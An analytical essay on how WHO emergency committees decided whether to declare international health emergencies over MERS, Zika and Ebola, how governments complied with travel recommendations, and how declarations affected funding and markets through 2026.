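After swine flu, WHO's committees had to advise on several outbreaks that were still poorly understood. The MERS committee never advised declaring an emergency. In February 2016 another committee took less than four hours to advise a declaration over clusters of birth defects that scientists suspected, but had not proved, were caused by the Zika virus. The committee on Ebola in the eastern DRC at first advised against a declaration, then advised one in July 2019 after a case in the city of Goma.

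### MERS: ten meetings and no declaration

The MERS virus is related to the SARS virus, and people outside hospitals catch it mainly from camels. WHO learned of the first case in September 2012. The committee first met on 9 July 2013, decided it needed more information, and arranged to meet again eight days later. By 11 July eight countries had reported 81 confirmed cases, 66 of them in Saudi Arabia, and 45 deaths, according to *Don’t forget the migrants*, a paper on Sri Lanka's preparations for the virus.

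On 17 July the members agreed unanimously that the event did not meet the conditions for an emergency, though they considered the situation "serious and of great concern". Chan accepted their assessment (WHO, 2013). The announcement gives no reason beyond a mention of "a risk-assessment approach" and does not discuss the parts of the definition.

In April 2014 countries reported more than 140 MERS cases, over four times the March figure, according to *What needs to be done to control the spread*. By the committee's fifth meeting, on 13 May, Saudi Arabia alone had more than 500 patients (Euronews, 2014). The members said their concern had "significantly increased", but they advised against a declaration because they saw "no evidence of sustained human-to-human transmission" (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *MERS-CoV [to 17 May 2014]* (2014)).

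Sustained transmission means steady spread from person to person, rather than short chains of infection that die out. The committee had good reason to consider it, since a virus that cannot spread this way is unlikely to cause a pandemic. But the definition of an international health emergency requires a risk to other countries and does not mention sustained transmission. Travellers had already carried MERS to Europe, Asia and the United States.

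In May 2015 the virus reached South Korea, where it eventually infected 186 people and killed 38. The committee met on 16 June. By 20 June, at least 1,338 people worldwide had caught the virus and 484 had died, according to *Identify-Isolate-Inform*, a guide for emergency doctors. WHO (2015) published a much fuller explanation this time. The virus had not changed significantly, and it was spreading mostly in crowded hospitals, where relatives stayed on the wards and patients moved between hospitals looking for treatment. The members saw no evidence of sustained spread outside hospitals. They also noted that South Korea, after a slow start, had acted strongly to trace contacts and stop them travelling.

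The strength of a country's response is reasonable to consider, because a country that is containing an outbreak by itself may not need international coordination. This argument against a declaration was weaker by the tenth meeting, on 2 September 2015, when the members complained that affected countries had not fully followed their advice. Some countries were not reporting people who had tested positive without symptoms, and research on how the virus passed from animals to people had made too little progress. According to *WHO Statement On The 10th Meeting Of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2015), the members expressed a "heightened sense of concern" and warned that MERS could spread widely if it reached a new setting, but they still advised against a declaration.

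The committee was right on its main question, which was whether MERS was spreading between people in a sustained way. *A framework for measuring timeliness in the outbreak response path*, which reviews the epidemic up to January 2019, counts 2,458 cases and 848 deaths in 27 countries, with no evidence of such spread. The meetings themselves may also have been useful. *What needs to be done to control the spread* argues that the regular statements reinforced the message that travel restrictions were unnecessary.

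### Zika: declaring because of what nobody knew

Mosquitoes spread Zika, which gives most people only mild flu-like symptoms. An outbreak began in Brazil in April 2015, and that September doctors in the state of Pernambuco saw a steep rise in microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads and often brain damage. On 30 November Brazil reported a microcephaly rate 20 times that of earlier years, according to *Zika Virus Infection and Microcephaly*. *The global spread of Zika virus* reported that by early 2016 the country had more than 4,000 recent microcephaly cases that might be connected with the virus, and that estimates of Zika infections there ranged from 440,000 to 1.3 million.

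The evidence linking Zika to microcephaly was suggestive. The birth defects had appeared where the virus was spreading, and laboratories had found its genetic material in the amniotic fluid of two women whose fetuses had microcephaly. But some of the reported increase may have come from better detection. The review *Zika Virus* points out that Brazil had probably missed cases in earlier years and had since adopted a more sensitive way of finding them. By the end of June 2016, doctors had confirmed 1,638 of 8,165 suspected cases of microcephaly and related disorders, and laboratories had confirmed Zika infection in 270 of the confirmed cases.

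The committee met on 1 February 2016, and Chan declared an emergency the same day over the clusters of microcephaly and other neurological disorders, not over Zika infection itself. *Zika, abortion and health emergencies* quotes an explanation that the decision rested on "what is not known about the clusters of microcephaly". The Zika committee treated gaps in knowledge as a reason to act, whereas members of the MERS committee had treated them as a reason to wait for more information.

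Declaring an emergency before the evidence is settled makes sense if the declaration helps to settle it. HospiMedica's *Zika Virus Declared a Global Public Health Emergency* (2016) reported that WHO recommended research into the suspected link between Zika and birth defects. Scientists later established that infection in pregnancy does cause them. An estimated 5% to 15% of babies are affected when the mother is known to have had Zika while pregnant. WHO ended the emergency on 18 November 2016, although mosquitoes were still spreading the virus.

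The MERS committee had also asked for research. In May 2014 it urged governments to start studies of patients and animals immediately, but sixteen months later it was "disappointed at the lack of information from the animal sector". The contrast with Zika is only limited evidence for declaring early, because the outbreaks differed in other ways. Zika threatened pregnant women across a region and would have attracted researchers anyway, while most MERS cases were in one country whose cooperation the researchers needed.

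### Ebola in the eastern DRC: three refusals

The outbreak began in the summer of 2018 in North Kivu and Ituri, where insecurity at times forced health teams to stop work. When the committee met on 17 October, its members were "deeply concerned" and wanted a more intensive response, but they advised against a declaration, according to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018). In WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2018), officials attributed this advice mainly to the strength and pace of the response already under way.

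On 12 April 2019 the members again advised against a declaration. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) records that they were worried about a recent increase in transmission and the risk to neighbouring countries. At these early meetings they thought the disease could well spread within the region but was unlikely to spread beyond the DRC's neighbours. The definition does not distinguish neighbouring countries from more distant ones, so a risk to Uganda or Rwanda counts as a risk to other countries.

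Ebola reached Uganda in June. The committee met on 14 June and said that the cluster of cases there was "not unexpected" and that a lack of money and overstretched staff were still holding back the response, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Ebola update* (2019). Its members called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that it had spread internationally and asked other countries to "step up funding and support", but concluded that it did not meet all three criteria.

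By elimination, the unmet criterion must have been the possible need for a coordinated international response, which is odd because the members had just asked for one. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports the committee's stated reason, which was that formal temporary recommendations would not have "enhanced" the response. The members also spent a long time discussing the "possible unintended consequences" of a declaration. They were therefore considering whether a declaration would help, although the definition concerns only the kind of event.

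A committee might reasonably see no point in declaring an emergency if it expects temporary recommendations to achieve nothing, but it could use that argument to reject almost any emergency in which health workers already knew what to do. David Fidler, a specialist in global health law whom Pielke quotes, accused the 2019 committee of "an astonishing lack of fidelity to the text" and of adding language that the Regulations do not contain.

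### Goma and the declaration of July 2019

On 14 July laboratories confirmed Ebola in a man who had travelled to Goma, a city of about two million people near the Rwandan border (WHO, 2019). By 16 July there had been 2,522 confirmed and probable cases, 1,698 of them fatal, according to *Ebola Public Health Emergency of International Concern, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019). The committee met on 17 July and advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros, by then Director-General, did so that day.

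WHO's bulletin described transmission that week as similar to recent weeks. The committee pointed to Goma, which it called "the gateway to the rest of the DRC and the world". A case in a large border city probably raised the risk of wider spread more than the Uganda cluster had, since responders had contained that cluster quickly. But the disease had already crossed a border by June, so it is hard to see how the event met the definition in July but not in June.

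The committee seems to have changed its mind partly about whether a declaration would be useful. Tedros said it was "time for the world to take notice and redouble our efforts" (PAHO, *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2019). In a statement the same day, the global health lawyer Lawrence Gostin (2019) welcomed the declaration as the clearest possible signal that WHO needed more money and staff.

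That is a good reason to want a declaration, but it fits the definition no better than the committee's earlier reasons for refusing one. The need for help was also not new. Attackers had struck the response 198 times since January, killing seven people and injuring 58 health workers and patients, according to *Public health round-up* (2019).

Laboratories eventually confirmed only four cases in Goma, perhaps partly because about 3,000 health workers there had been vaccinated by 15 July. The small number therefore does not show that the alarm was unnecessary.

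### How consistently committees applied the definition

Mullen and colleagues, including Gostin, analysed the committee statements WHO had published on its website by early 2020. For each statement, they recorded which of the three criteria the committee had relied on, explicitly or implicitly, and the words it had used. They also noted other recurring factors, such as gaps in knowledge, an upcoming large gathering or a difficult setting for the response. They excluded press conferences because officials' explanations there depended on journalists' questions.

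The table sets out their findings for three of the decisions.

| Decision | Extraordinary event | Risk of international spread | Need for a coordinated response | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, 2013–2015 | Not stated | Stated | Implied at the last meeting | No |
| Zika, 1 February 2016 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Ebola, 14 June 2019 | Stated | Stated | Not accepted, though the committee asked for more support | No |

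The Zika committee advised declaring an emergency without saying that the event met any of the criteria, while the Ebola committee advised against a declaration after agreeing that the event met two of them. In 2016, the yellow fever committee described a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but still advised against a declaration.

Committees also gave the same fact different weight. They called swine flu and Zika "extraordinary" partly because of gaps in knowledge about the virus, but no committee used that word for MERS or, in January 2020, for COVID-19, although both viruses were new. For swine flu, polio and Ebola in West Africa, the need for international coordination was enough, but for the 2018 outbreak in Équateur, the committee thought a declaration unnecessary because the existing response was "rapid and comprehensive".

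The study's 66 statements cover only nine events, and a third of the statements come from the polio committee, which mostly renewed one emergency. Mullen and colleagues acknowledge that a short public statement may leave out criteria that the members discussed at length. Some of their coding is also open to dispute. They report that the MERS committee did not treat the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, as adding to the risk of international spread. But at its tenth meeting the committee warned that the Hajj was about to start and that many pilgrims would go home to countries with weak health systems, which sounds very much like a warning about international spread.

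*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* examined 101 statements up to November 2023 and also found that the criteria were applied inconsistently. It reports that the Zika committee mentioned "geographic spread", whereas Mullen and colleagues found nothing about international spread at the first meeting. This disagreement over what the statements contain supports the complaint that they are unclear.

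Mullen and colleagues want every committee to state whether the event meets each criterion, and why. They would train members in the Regulations and add legal experts, whom none of the committees had included. These changes would be easy to make, and it's hard to see a good argument against them. They also want committees to stop considering political and social consequences, including the danger that governments will respond with travel and trade restrictions.

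That proposal is harder to judge. Article 12 lists interference with international traffic as a factor, but it leaves the Director-General to weigh the factors. If the committee kept to the definition, the public could see when he disagreed with it and why. He would then have to defend an unpopular decision without the committee's support, though, and he may prefer a committee that does some of the political weighing for him.

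### Precaution against credibility

People who want early declarations usually argue that WHO can withdraw one with little harm if the outbreak dies out, whereas a missed epidemic could kill thousands. Those who prefer to wait worry that governments may take the next alarm less seriously after a false one.

Simple arithmetic helps compare the two arguments. Let F be the harm from declaring an emergency over an outbreak that would have stayed small. Let M be the harm that a timely declaration would prevent in a large outbreak, minus any harm the declaration itself would cause. If p is the chance that the outbreak becomes large, WHO should declare an emergency when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). The units below are invented.

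| Assumption | False alarm (F) | Missed alarm (M) | Declare if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO can withdraw the alarm cheaply | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A false alarm also takes a tenth off the value of the next real one | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| A false alarm also takes a quarter off the value of the next real one | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| The alarm lasts for years or leads to border closures | 5 | 20 | 20% |
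| A declaration achieves little even in a large outbreak | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The credibility argument raises the threshold for declaring considerably, but WHO should declare at odds of about one in four even if a false alarm reduces the value of the next declaration by a quarter. The threshold is highest when declarations achieve little. The case for precaution therefore depends on M, which nobody has measured.

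WHO declared the Zika emergency early and ended it within ten months, and supporters of precaution might cite it for that reason. However, it does not show how easily WHO can withdraw a false alarm, because the suspected link turned out to be real. Swine flu was closer to a false alarm, and WHO was slow to withdraw it and faced a backlash that *Is England facing an opioid epidemic?*, a paper on an unrelated subject, still mentions. Polio shows that an emergency can also be very hard to end. If WHO had declared an emergency over MERS in 2013, the virus would have gone on passing from camels to people, and each new hospital outbreak would have been a reason to keep the emergency in place.

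The evidence for the credibility argument is also thin. *Rumor as ethical vernacular* describes how some residents of Goma suspected outsiders of prolonging the Ebola crisis to keep themselves in business, but their suspicion drew on 30 years of foreign intervention and not only on WHO's alarm. Criticism over swine flu may have made WHO itself more cautious. The West African Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and global commissions later criticised WHO for declaring an emergency four months after the disease had spread internationally. But it is difficult to show that the earlier criticism caused the delay.

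Refusing to declare an emergency can also damage credibility. In June 2019 the committee told governments that the Ebola outbreak was extraordinary, had crossed a border and needed more of their money, but was not an international emergency. Governments reluctant to contribute could have used that decision to justify giving nothing.

On balance, precaution seems the better guide, mainly because the definition requires only a risk. A cautious committee can misjudge how an outbreak will turn out and still apply the definition correctly. Members may legitimately worry that a declaration would do harm, but the Regulations include no separate test for this, so they can act on that worry only by finding that the event fails the definition. Committees have most often mentioned the risk that governments would respond with travel and trade restrictions. How reasonable that fear is depends on what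 governments have done after earlier declarations.

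## 2014–2026: how far states follow the recommendations

The committees' fear of travel and trade restrictions was reasonable. During swine flu and again during the West African Ebola epidemic, about a quarter of governments imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's recommendations, and almost all did in early 2020.

### What WHO asks governments to do

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the temporary recommendations for the current Ebola emergency, which differ widely between countries. WHO asked the DRC and Uganda to report cases daily, follow each patient's contacts for 21 days, screen everyone leaving the country with a questionnaire and a temperature check, and stop patients and contacts from travelling abroad. It asked neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams and to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours. It asked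 much less of other governments, mainly that they inform travellers, prepare to bring home exposed citizens, and leave flights and borders open.

The affected countries therefore have to do most of the work, while distant ones mostly need to avoid restrictions such as border closures. The main studies of compliance cover the distant countries, probably because outsiders can see a closed border more easily than poor contact tracing.

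The recommendations are not binding, although governments considered a proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the Regulations during the negotiations over the 2024 amendments. According to Nannini and Burci, the recommendations still serve as a benchmark. WHO expects countries to do at least as much as it recommends, and Article 43 covers governments that want to do more.

### When a government may go further

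Article 43 lets a government take a stricter measure than WHO recommends if the measure protects health at least as well. The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than "reasonably available alternatives" that would give the protection the government wants (quoted in Rhymer and Speare 2016, *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*). The government needs public health grounds or scientific evidence, and it must report the measure to WHO within 48 hours. Nannini and Burci trace the approach to world trade law, which lets countries restrict imports to protect health as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily.

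A travel ban that contradicts WHO's advice is not automatically illegal, so counting such bans does not show how often states broke the law. Some restrictions would be hard to defend, though. During the West African epidemic, Afghanistan required travellers to have a medical certificate saying they were free of Ebola. The disease can take 21 days to appear, and a test may miss it until the third day of symptoms, so a certificate could not prove this. Iraq also demanded certificates but exempted people with diplomatic passports. Tejpar and Hoffman argue in *Canada’s Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak* that Canada's visa restrictions broke Article 43 because they went against the best evidence on how the virus spreads.

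Canada faced no obvious repercussions, and Rhymer and Speare consider the lack of clear consequences a weakness of the Regulations. WHO has said that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to comply. But it counted 47 countries that imposed excessive restrictions over Ebola and told Worsnop (2017), who studies how governments respond to outbreaks, that it did not plan to publish the list. In *Provoking Barriers*, she calls this reluctance understandable because WHO depends on the same governments for money and cooperation.

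Other countries have also done little to punish offenders. In 2009 most of the bans on pork imports targeted the United States. It warned governments to lift them, but Worsnop found no evidence that it punished any that refused.

### Counting the Ebola restrictions

When WHO declared the West African emergency in August 2014, it advised against any general ban on travel or trade. In March and April 2015 Rhymer and Speare searched government websites, and then travel and news sites, to see what each country had done. They wrote to embassies when the information was missing or contradictory. Of the 187 countries for which they found usable information, 58 (31%) had gone beyond WHO's advice:

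- 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola;
- eight demanded a medical certificate;
- six imposed quarantine;
- Kazakhstan turned away citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there.

Ten high-income countries banned entry, including Australia, which insisted that its policy was not a travel ban. Fifteen of the 35 countries in WHO's Americas region banned entry, as did 18 of 47 in its African region, but only one of 53, Romania, did so in its European region.

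Worsnop counted 44 countries, while Rhymer and Speare counted 58. She left out countries whose only measure was quarantine, which explains at most six of the 14 extra countries, and she stopped counting in January 2015. Even Rhymer and Speare may have missed some, because they searched seven months after the declaration, when some governments had already relaxed their rules.

### Do declarations cause border closures?

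Worsnop also dated each country's restrictions. Guinea had reported the Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but only the Gambia and Bahrain imposed restrictions before the declaration of 8 August. Other governments began the next day, and almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks. After allowing for the number of cases, she estimated that 1.29 more countries a day imposed restrictions in those two weeks than at other times. The number of cases and deaths did not predict when governments acted.

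News coverage may explain part of this. Two infected American health workers had flown home on 2 August, and Spain had a confirmed case by 7 August. Worsnop also controlled for the number of articles with "Ebola" in the headline, and the two weeks still stood out. She considered whether rich countries had become frightened, pressed WHO to declare an emergency and then closed their borders, but they were no more likely than others to act in those two weeks.

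This is good evidence that the declaration triggered restrictions, though it comes from one epidemic and other events had a similar effect. A second wave of restrictions followed in mid-October, just after a nurse in Texas caught Ebola from a patient. Governments also overreacted long before WHO could declare emergencies. In 1965, 33 countries responded to a cholera outbreak in Asia with restrictions that the rules of the time did not allow.

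A committee that advises against a declaration for fear of border closures may prevent or delay some closures. But it also withholds a formal warning from all the governments that would have followed the recommendations. There were 150 such governments in 2014.

### Why governments do it

Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, examined why some states disregarded WHO's recommendations during the swine flu pandemic. On 26 April 2009 WHO recommended against restrictions on trade and travel, and 47 of its 193 members imposed them anyway. Forty-two banned imports of pigs, pork or other meat, although pork did not spread the disease.

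Worsnop argues that governments impose restrictions for political cover, so that if the disease arrives and people die, ministers can point to something they did to keep it out. Such cover should matter most to a government that voters can remove and whose health system might not cope. She tested the idea with a standard score for democracy, from −10 to 10, and classed a health system as weak if the country could not diagnose the relevant type of influenza virus. Among countries scoring 7, those with weak systems were 28 percentage points more likely to impose restrictions. She estimated a 38% chance for El Salvador and 10% for Colombia, which was equally democratic but better prepared. Democracy by itself made no clear difference.

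In her most striking case, Jordan banned fresh pork from the United States but still allowed frozen and heat-treated pork, the only kinds it had been buying. A Jordanian agriculture official called the ban a precaution taken because of "public pressure and fear".

The ability to diagnose one virus is a crude measure of a health system, and an import ban on pork costs most governments little. The explanation also fits Ebola less well, since neither democracy nor health spending on its own predicted which countries acted in the first two weeks after that declaration. Being in Africa did, which suggests that closeness to the outbreak mattered too.

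### Early 2020

WHO recommended against travel and trade restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020. Seif Al-Abri, who ran disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, passed this advice on to a government committee on 3 February. Half an hour after the meeting he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China (Eaton and Humphreys 2020, *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*). He apologised to his contacts at WHO but said the decision was "a question for national governments".

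Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) report in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations* that almost every government made the same decision. They regard this as tragic, since the governments had drawn up the procedures themselves. It is less clear that each government acted foolishly. Kobayashi and Heinrich cite research suggesting that travel bans do little to keep a disease out, especially once it is spreading inside the country, but they acknowledge gaps in the evidence. WHO also considers the harm a ban does elsewhere, such as holding up medical supplies. Ministers answer to voters at home and have little reason to consider that harm, so a ban that is bad for the world can still look sensible to the government imposing it.

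They also tested whether knowing WHO's view would reduce support for travel bans. Respondents in the United States and Britain read an invented news article about a future influenza pandemic in which the government was leaning towards a ban. In some versions, the opposition party criticised the ban, and some mentioned WHO's advice against it. Criticism from the opposition lowered support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest shift, and criticism that cited WHO lowered it by about another quarter.

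Citing WHO did not make opposition parties look more competent, and criticising a ban often lowered their standing somewhat. That may help explain why they mostly stayed silent or supported the restrictions in 2020.

### The incentive to report late

Border closures can also make the next outbreak harder to detect. Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade in the spring of 2009, according to the figures Worsnop uses. *Outbreak Related Travel Restrictions* reports that nearly a million travellers cancelled trips there, at an estimated cost of $2.8 billion to the tourist industry. Many of them presumably cancelled without any government telling them to, so Mexico would have lost money even if every state had followed WHO's advice.

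South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and other governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. The bans penalised the region for information that every other country could use. A government with good laboratories could reasonably conclude that it would be better off searching less for new variants, or waiting a few weeks to report them.

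Worsnop describes this as a commitment problem. Before an outbreak, every government would like the others to promise to keep their borders open, because countries report outbreaks sooner if they don't expect border closures, and early reports protect everyone. Once an outbreak starts, each government has reasons to break that promise. A health minister can anticipate this when deciding whether to report.

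Suppose that reporting an outbreak would bring a government help worth H, but would also lead other countries to impose barriers that cause it a loss of C. If the government conceals the outbreak, there is a chance q that the world finds out anyway, in which case it suffers the barriers, gets no help and loses a further R for having lied. Reporting is the better choice when H + q × R is greater than (1 − q) × C. With invented values of 10 for C, 2 for H and 3 for R, a government should report only if the chance of exposure is above about 62%. If the loss from barriers is halved, the threshold falls to about 38%.

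The 2005 reform gave WHO the power to share unofficial reports, which makes a concealed outbreak more likely to be exposed. This may have encouraged disclosure even though governments kept imposing barriers. Ge (2022), a working paper, argues that governments which might once have stayed silent now disclose outbreaks more often for this reason. Worsnop is less optimistic. She cites *Concealing Disease*, her analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, as evidence that fear of barriers leads governments to hold back reports.

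They may both be right about different kinds of outbreak. Journalists and doctors can notice an unusual cluster of deaths, so a government is unlikely to hide one for long. Only laboratories that sequence the virus can detect a new variant, and a country that does this well is often the only one able to report it. Travel bans therefore probably discourage reporting most in cases like Omicron.

### Whether non-binding advice still matters

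Most governments followed WHO's advice in both 2009 and 2014, as defenders of the present system can point out. Some scholars whom Worsnop discusses think governments have come to accept a norm against excessive restrictions. Worsnop herself suggests that WHO persuaded some governments by telling them which measures would not work. But some countries would never have considered a ban, so the share that complied overstates WHO's influence.

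The advice may also protect governments that want to keep their borders open. In October 2014 about 70% of Americans wanted tighter border measures against Ebola, and many members of Congress criticised President Obama for not banning travel. But the United States is not among the 58 countries on Rhymer and Speare's list. A president under such pressure can tell frightened voters that WHO advises against a ban, and the survey experiments suggest that this would persuade some of them. Nobody knows how much WHO's advice influenced Obama's decision.

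This protection failed in early 2020, when the threat seemed close to almost everyone. The norm seems to hold mainly when most governments regard the disease as a problem for other countries. It still helps a country like the DRC, whose outbreaks rarely spread far, but it is little help in a pandemic.

### The advice of May 2026

On 17 May 2026, the day Tedros declared the current Ebola emergency, WHO told countries outside the affected region that none of them "should close its borders" or restrict travel and trade. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) says that governments usually take such measures out of fear. It warns that these measures damage local economies, slow the response and push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks for disease. WHO gave much the same reasons when it declared the earlier emergency in the DRC in 2019.

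Five days later, after the committee had met, WHO's wording was milder. The temporary recommendations state that, at the time of issue, WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. They also ask governments to discourage travel to areas where the virus is present. A government could easily treat a ban as a breach of WHO's earlier statement, but the temporary recommendations leave it more room to argue that circumstances have changed.

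WHO also asked governments to report any measure affecting international traffic and to submit a standard form every three months on how they were carrying out the recommendations. Nannini and Burci noted in 2024 that the Regulations provide no way to monitor this, and that WHO's annual reports give only combined figures, broken down at most by region. The new reports could fill the gap if governments send them and WHO publishes them country by country, but WHO's handling of its list of 47 countries gives little reason to expect it to do so.

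## 2014–2026: effects on funding, markets and public fear

A declaration can matter even where governments ignore WHO's travel advice. WHO hopes it will bring in money and speed up research, while affected countries fear it will drive away tourists and investors. The declaration's own effect is hard to isolate because WHO declares an emergency when an outbreak is getting worse, and a worsening outbreak by itself influences donors and investors. To separate the two effects, it helps to look at what people were already doing before the declaration, at outbreaks that WHO never declared emergencies, and at programmes that start when WHO makes a declaration.

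### WHO's own emergency money

WHO keeps a small reserve fund to respond quickly to outbreaks, often within 24 hours. According to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*, the fund released $500,000 for Ebola on 15 May 2026, two days before Tedros declared the emergency, and another $3.4 million on 19 May. In remarks published the next day (WHO, 2026), Tedros gave the total as $3.9 million and said there were almost 600 suspected cases.

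The second payment was nearly seven times the first, so the declaration may have helped. But suspected cases had also more than doubled in those five days, and WHO can use the fund without a declaration. In 2025 the fund paid out nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies, when only polio and mpox were under a declaration. That year it spent $2 million on an Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Kasai province, which WHO never declared an international emergency.

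The fund is also small. By 18 May 2026 donors had given it $5.9 million for the year, and the first two Ebola payments equalled two-thirds of that, so any large response depends on what governments and development banks decide to give.

### What donors gave after earlier declarations

WHO declared the West African Ebola emergency in August 2014, when there were about 1,100 cases. The United States took roughly six more weeks to commit $750 million and plan the deployment of 3,000 military personnel, and by then there were more than 6,500 cases, according to *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*. China had sent its first aid package in April, but large-scale help from most countries arrived only after August and September, once the global danger was clearer, according to *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*.

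*Understanding Ebola* dates the start of the international scale-up to 9 July 2014, when the UN Security Council issued a statement of concern, a month before WHO's declaration. Donors therefore seem to have responded mainly to the size of the epidemic. But a $750 million commitment takes time to arrange, and the declaration may have prompted Washington to start arranging it. Because cases grew sixfold over the same weeks, the timing fits either explanation.

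Funding totals are also hard to interpret. *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* (Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck, 2021) compared three funding databases with figures from published articles. It separated pledges (announcements), commitments (firm written obligations) and disbursements (actual transfers). It found that Ebola disbursements for 2014 to 2019 ranged from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion depending on the source, and Zika disbursements from $154 million to $1.9 billion. Some of the higher figures probably count the same money twice, once when a government gives it to a UN agency and again when the agency passes it on.

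Only one of the three databases gives exact transfer dates, and it relies on donors to report them. It is therefore difficult to compare funding before and after any declaration, and nearly impossible for the 2019 one. The database that tracks health aid by recipient ends in 2018, when it recorded just $0.8 million for Ebola in the DRC.

Money that follows a declaration may also never reach the affected countries. The articles that Quirk and colleagues reviewed indicate that US agencies and jurisdictions received 95% of American funding for Zika. Sierra Leone did receive more money during the Ebola epidemic, with total aid rising from $484 million in 2013 to $1 billion in 2015. *Did aid to the Ebola crisis divert aid* found that donors mostly gave the Ebola money in addition to their support for mothers and newborns.

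### The pledges of 2026

Five days after the current Ebola declaration, the UN's humanitarian office allocated up to $60 million. At a ministerial meeting in the last week of May, governments and other donors announced about $499 million, including $160 million from the World Bank and $82 million from the United States, according to Channels TV's *Africa Secures $498.8m Ebola Response Pledges* (2026). The DRC had only 105 confirmed cases at that point, though many more suspected ones. The size and speed of this funding are the best evidence that the declaration had some effect on donors.

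But donors withdrew much of the money they had pledged almost immediately. The Citizen's *Funding pledges for Ebola outbreak almost halved, Africa CDC says* (2026) reported on 28 May that the total had fallen to around $290 million. Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), said that some donors had rung him the day after pledging to say "no, it was a mistake". By 5 June the total was $315.8 million, according to CP24's *WHO launches US$518 million plan to curb Africa Ebola outbreak* (2026), still well short of what the plan required.

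The Pandemic Fund, which pays for countries' outbreak preparedness, also acted in late May. Its *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) announced emergency procedures that could provide up to $220.6 million, and noted that the decision followed the declarations by WHO and Africa CDC. Africa CDC's declaration makes it harder to credit WHO alone. About four-fifths of the money was already in existing projects, and the board was letting countries spend it on Ebola instead.

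Far larger pledges came later. African heads of state and their partners pledged $910 million at a meeting that summer, according to Zawya's *African Union High-Level Meeting mobilizes USD 910 million in pledges*. The total reached about $2.9 billion on 23 September, after foreign ministers met in New York at the invitation of the United States, according to Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026). By then the DRC had 7,773 confirmed cases, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC hails 2.9-bln-USD pledge at G20+ Ebola meeting, urges rapid rollout* (2026). As in 2014, most of the money followed the growth in cases rather than the declaration four months earlier.

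Kaseya estimated that only $700 million to $800 million of the headline figure was new money (The Standard, *Ebola watch*). In early November he said that two-thirds of the pledged funds had still not arrived (Yeni Şafak, *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*).

The United States froze its international health aid in January 2025 (Cullinan 2026, *US Withdrawal of Global Health Funding*), so some of the 2026 pledges may have replaced support that would otherwise already have been in place. A declaration also cannot make up for a general fall in aid. *From PHEIC to PHECs* reports that declining foreign aid left the mpox response in Africa about $220 million short.

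Declarations also don't seem to have changed long-term spending. WHO declared four emergencies between 2016 and 2022, and *Follow the money* found that the distribution of international funding for outbreak preparedness stayed fairly stable in that period, apart from a surge in COVID-19 vaccination. *What Money Can (and Can't) Buy for the Global Coronavirus Response*, a 2020 post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, argued that crisis money distracts governments from investing in health systems. The stable figures don't show such damage, but they also provide little evidence that each emergency persuaded donors to prepare better for the next.

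### The 100-day clock

The 100 Days Mission is an international target for having accurate rapid tests, a first treatment and vaccines ready for large-scale use within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress, announced in *Day Zero* (2026) that WHO's Ebola declaration had started the 100-day countdown. Tedros had not declared a pandemic emergency, so IPPS was using the lower level of alarm as the starting point.

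A provincial laboratory in Bunia first used the standard Ebola test, which works best on the more common Zaire species of the virus, and got negative results. This contributed to a four-week delay in detecting the outbreak, which was caused by the Bundibugyo species. The licensed vaccines and antibody treatments also target the Zaire species, and a vaccine designed to cover Bundibugyo was still in early preclinical development.

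The 100 days ended on 25 August. Three months later, Global Health EDCTP3, a partnership that funds clinical research in Africa, announced fast-track research projects in *Four new projects launched to respond to Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026). Other research had begun earlier, so this does not show that the mission achieved nothing. A shared start date gives funders and regulators a schedule and lets outsiders see when they miss it. But the declaration could not make up for years in which few companies had worked on this species.

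### Share prices and trade

Economists often measure the effect of news on share prices with an event study. They use earlier trading to estimate how a share would normally have moved on a given day, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news. The method works well when a single surprise comes on a day with little other news, which is rare in an epidemic.

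*The link Between Stock Exchange Sectors and Indices* examined Romanian share indices on 11 March 2020, the day WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, and found abnormal falls of between 3.36% and 5.09%. But Romania had its first case ten trading days earlier and began its lockdown within the next three trading days, so investors had plenty of other bad news. The date was also six weeks after the formal emergency declaration, and the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the Regulations at that time. The study therefore reveals little about how the declaration itself affected the market.

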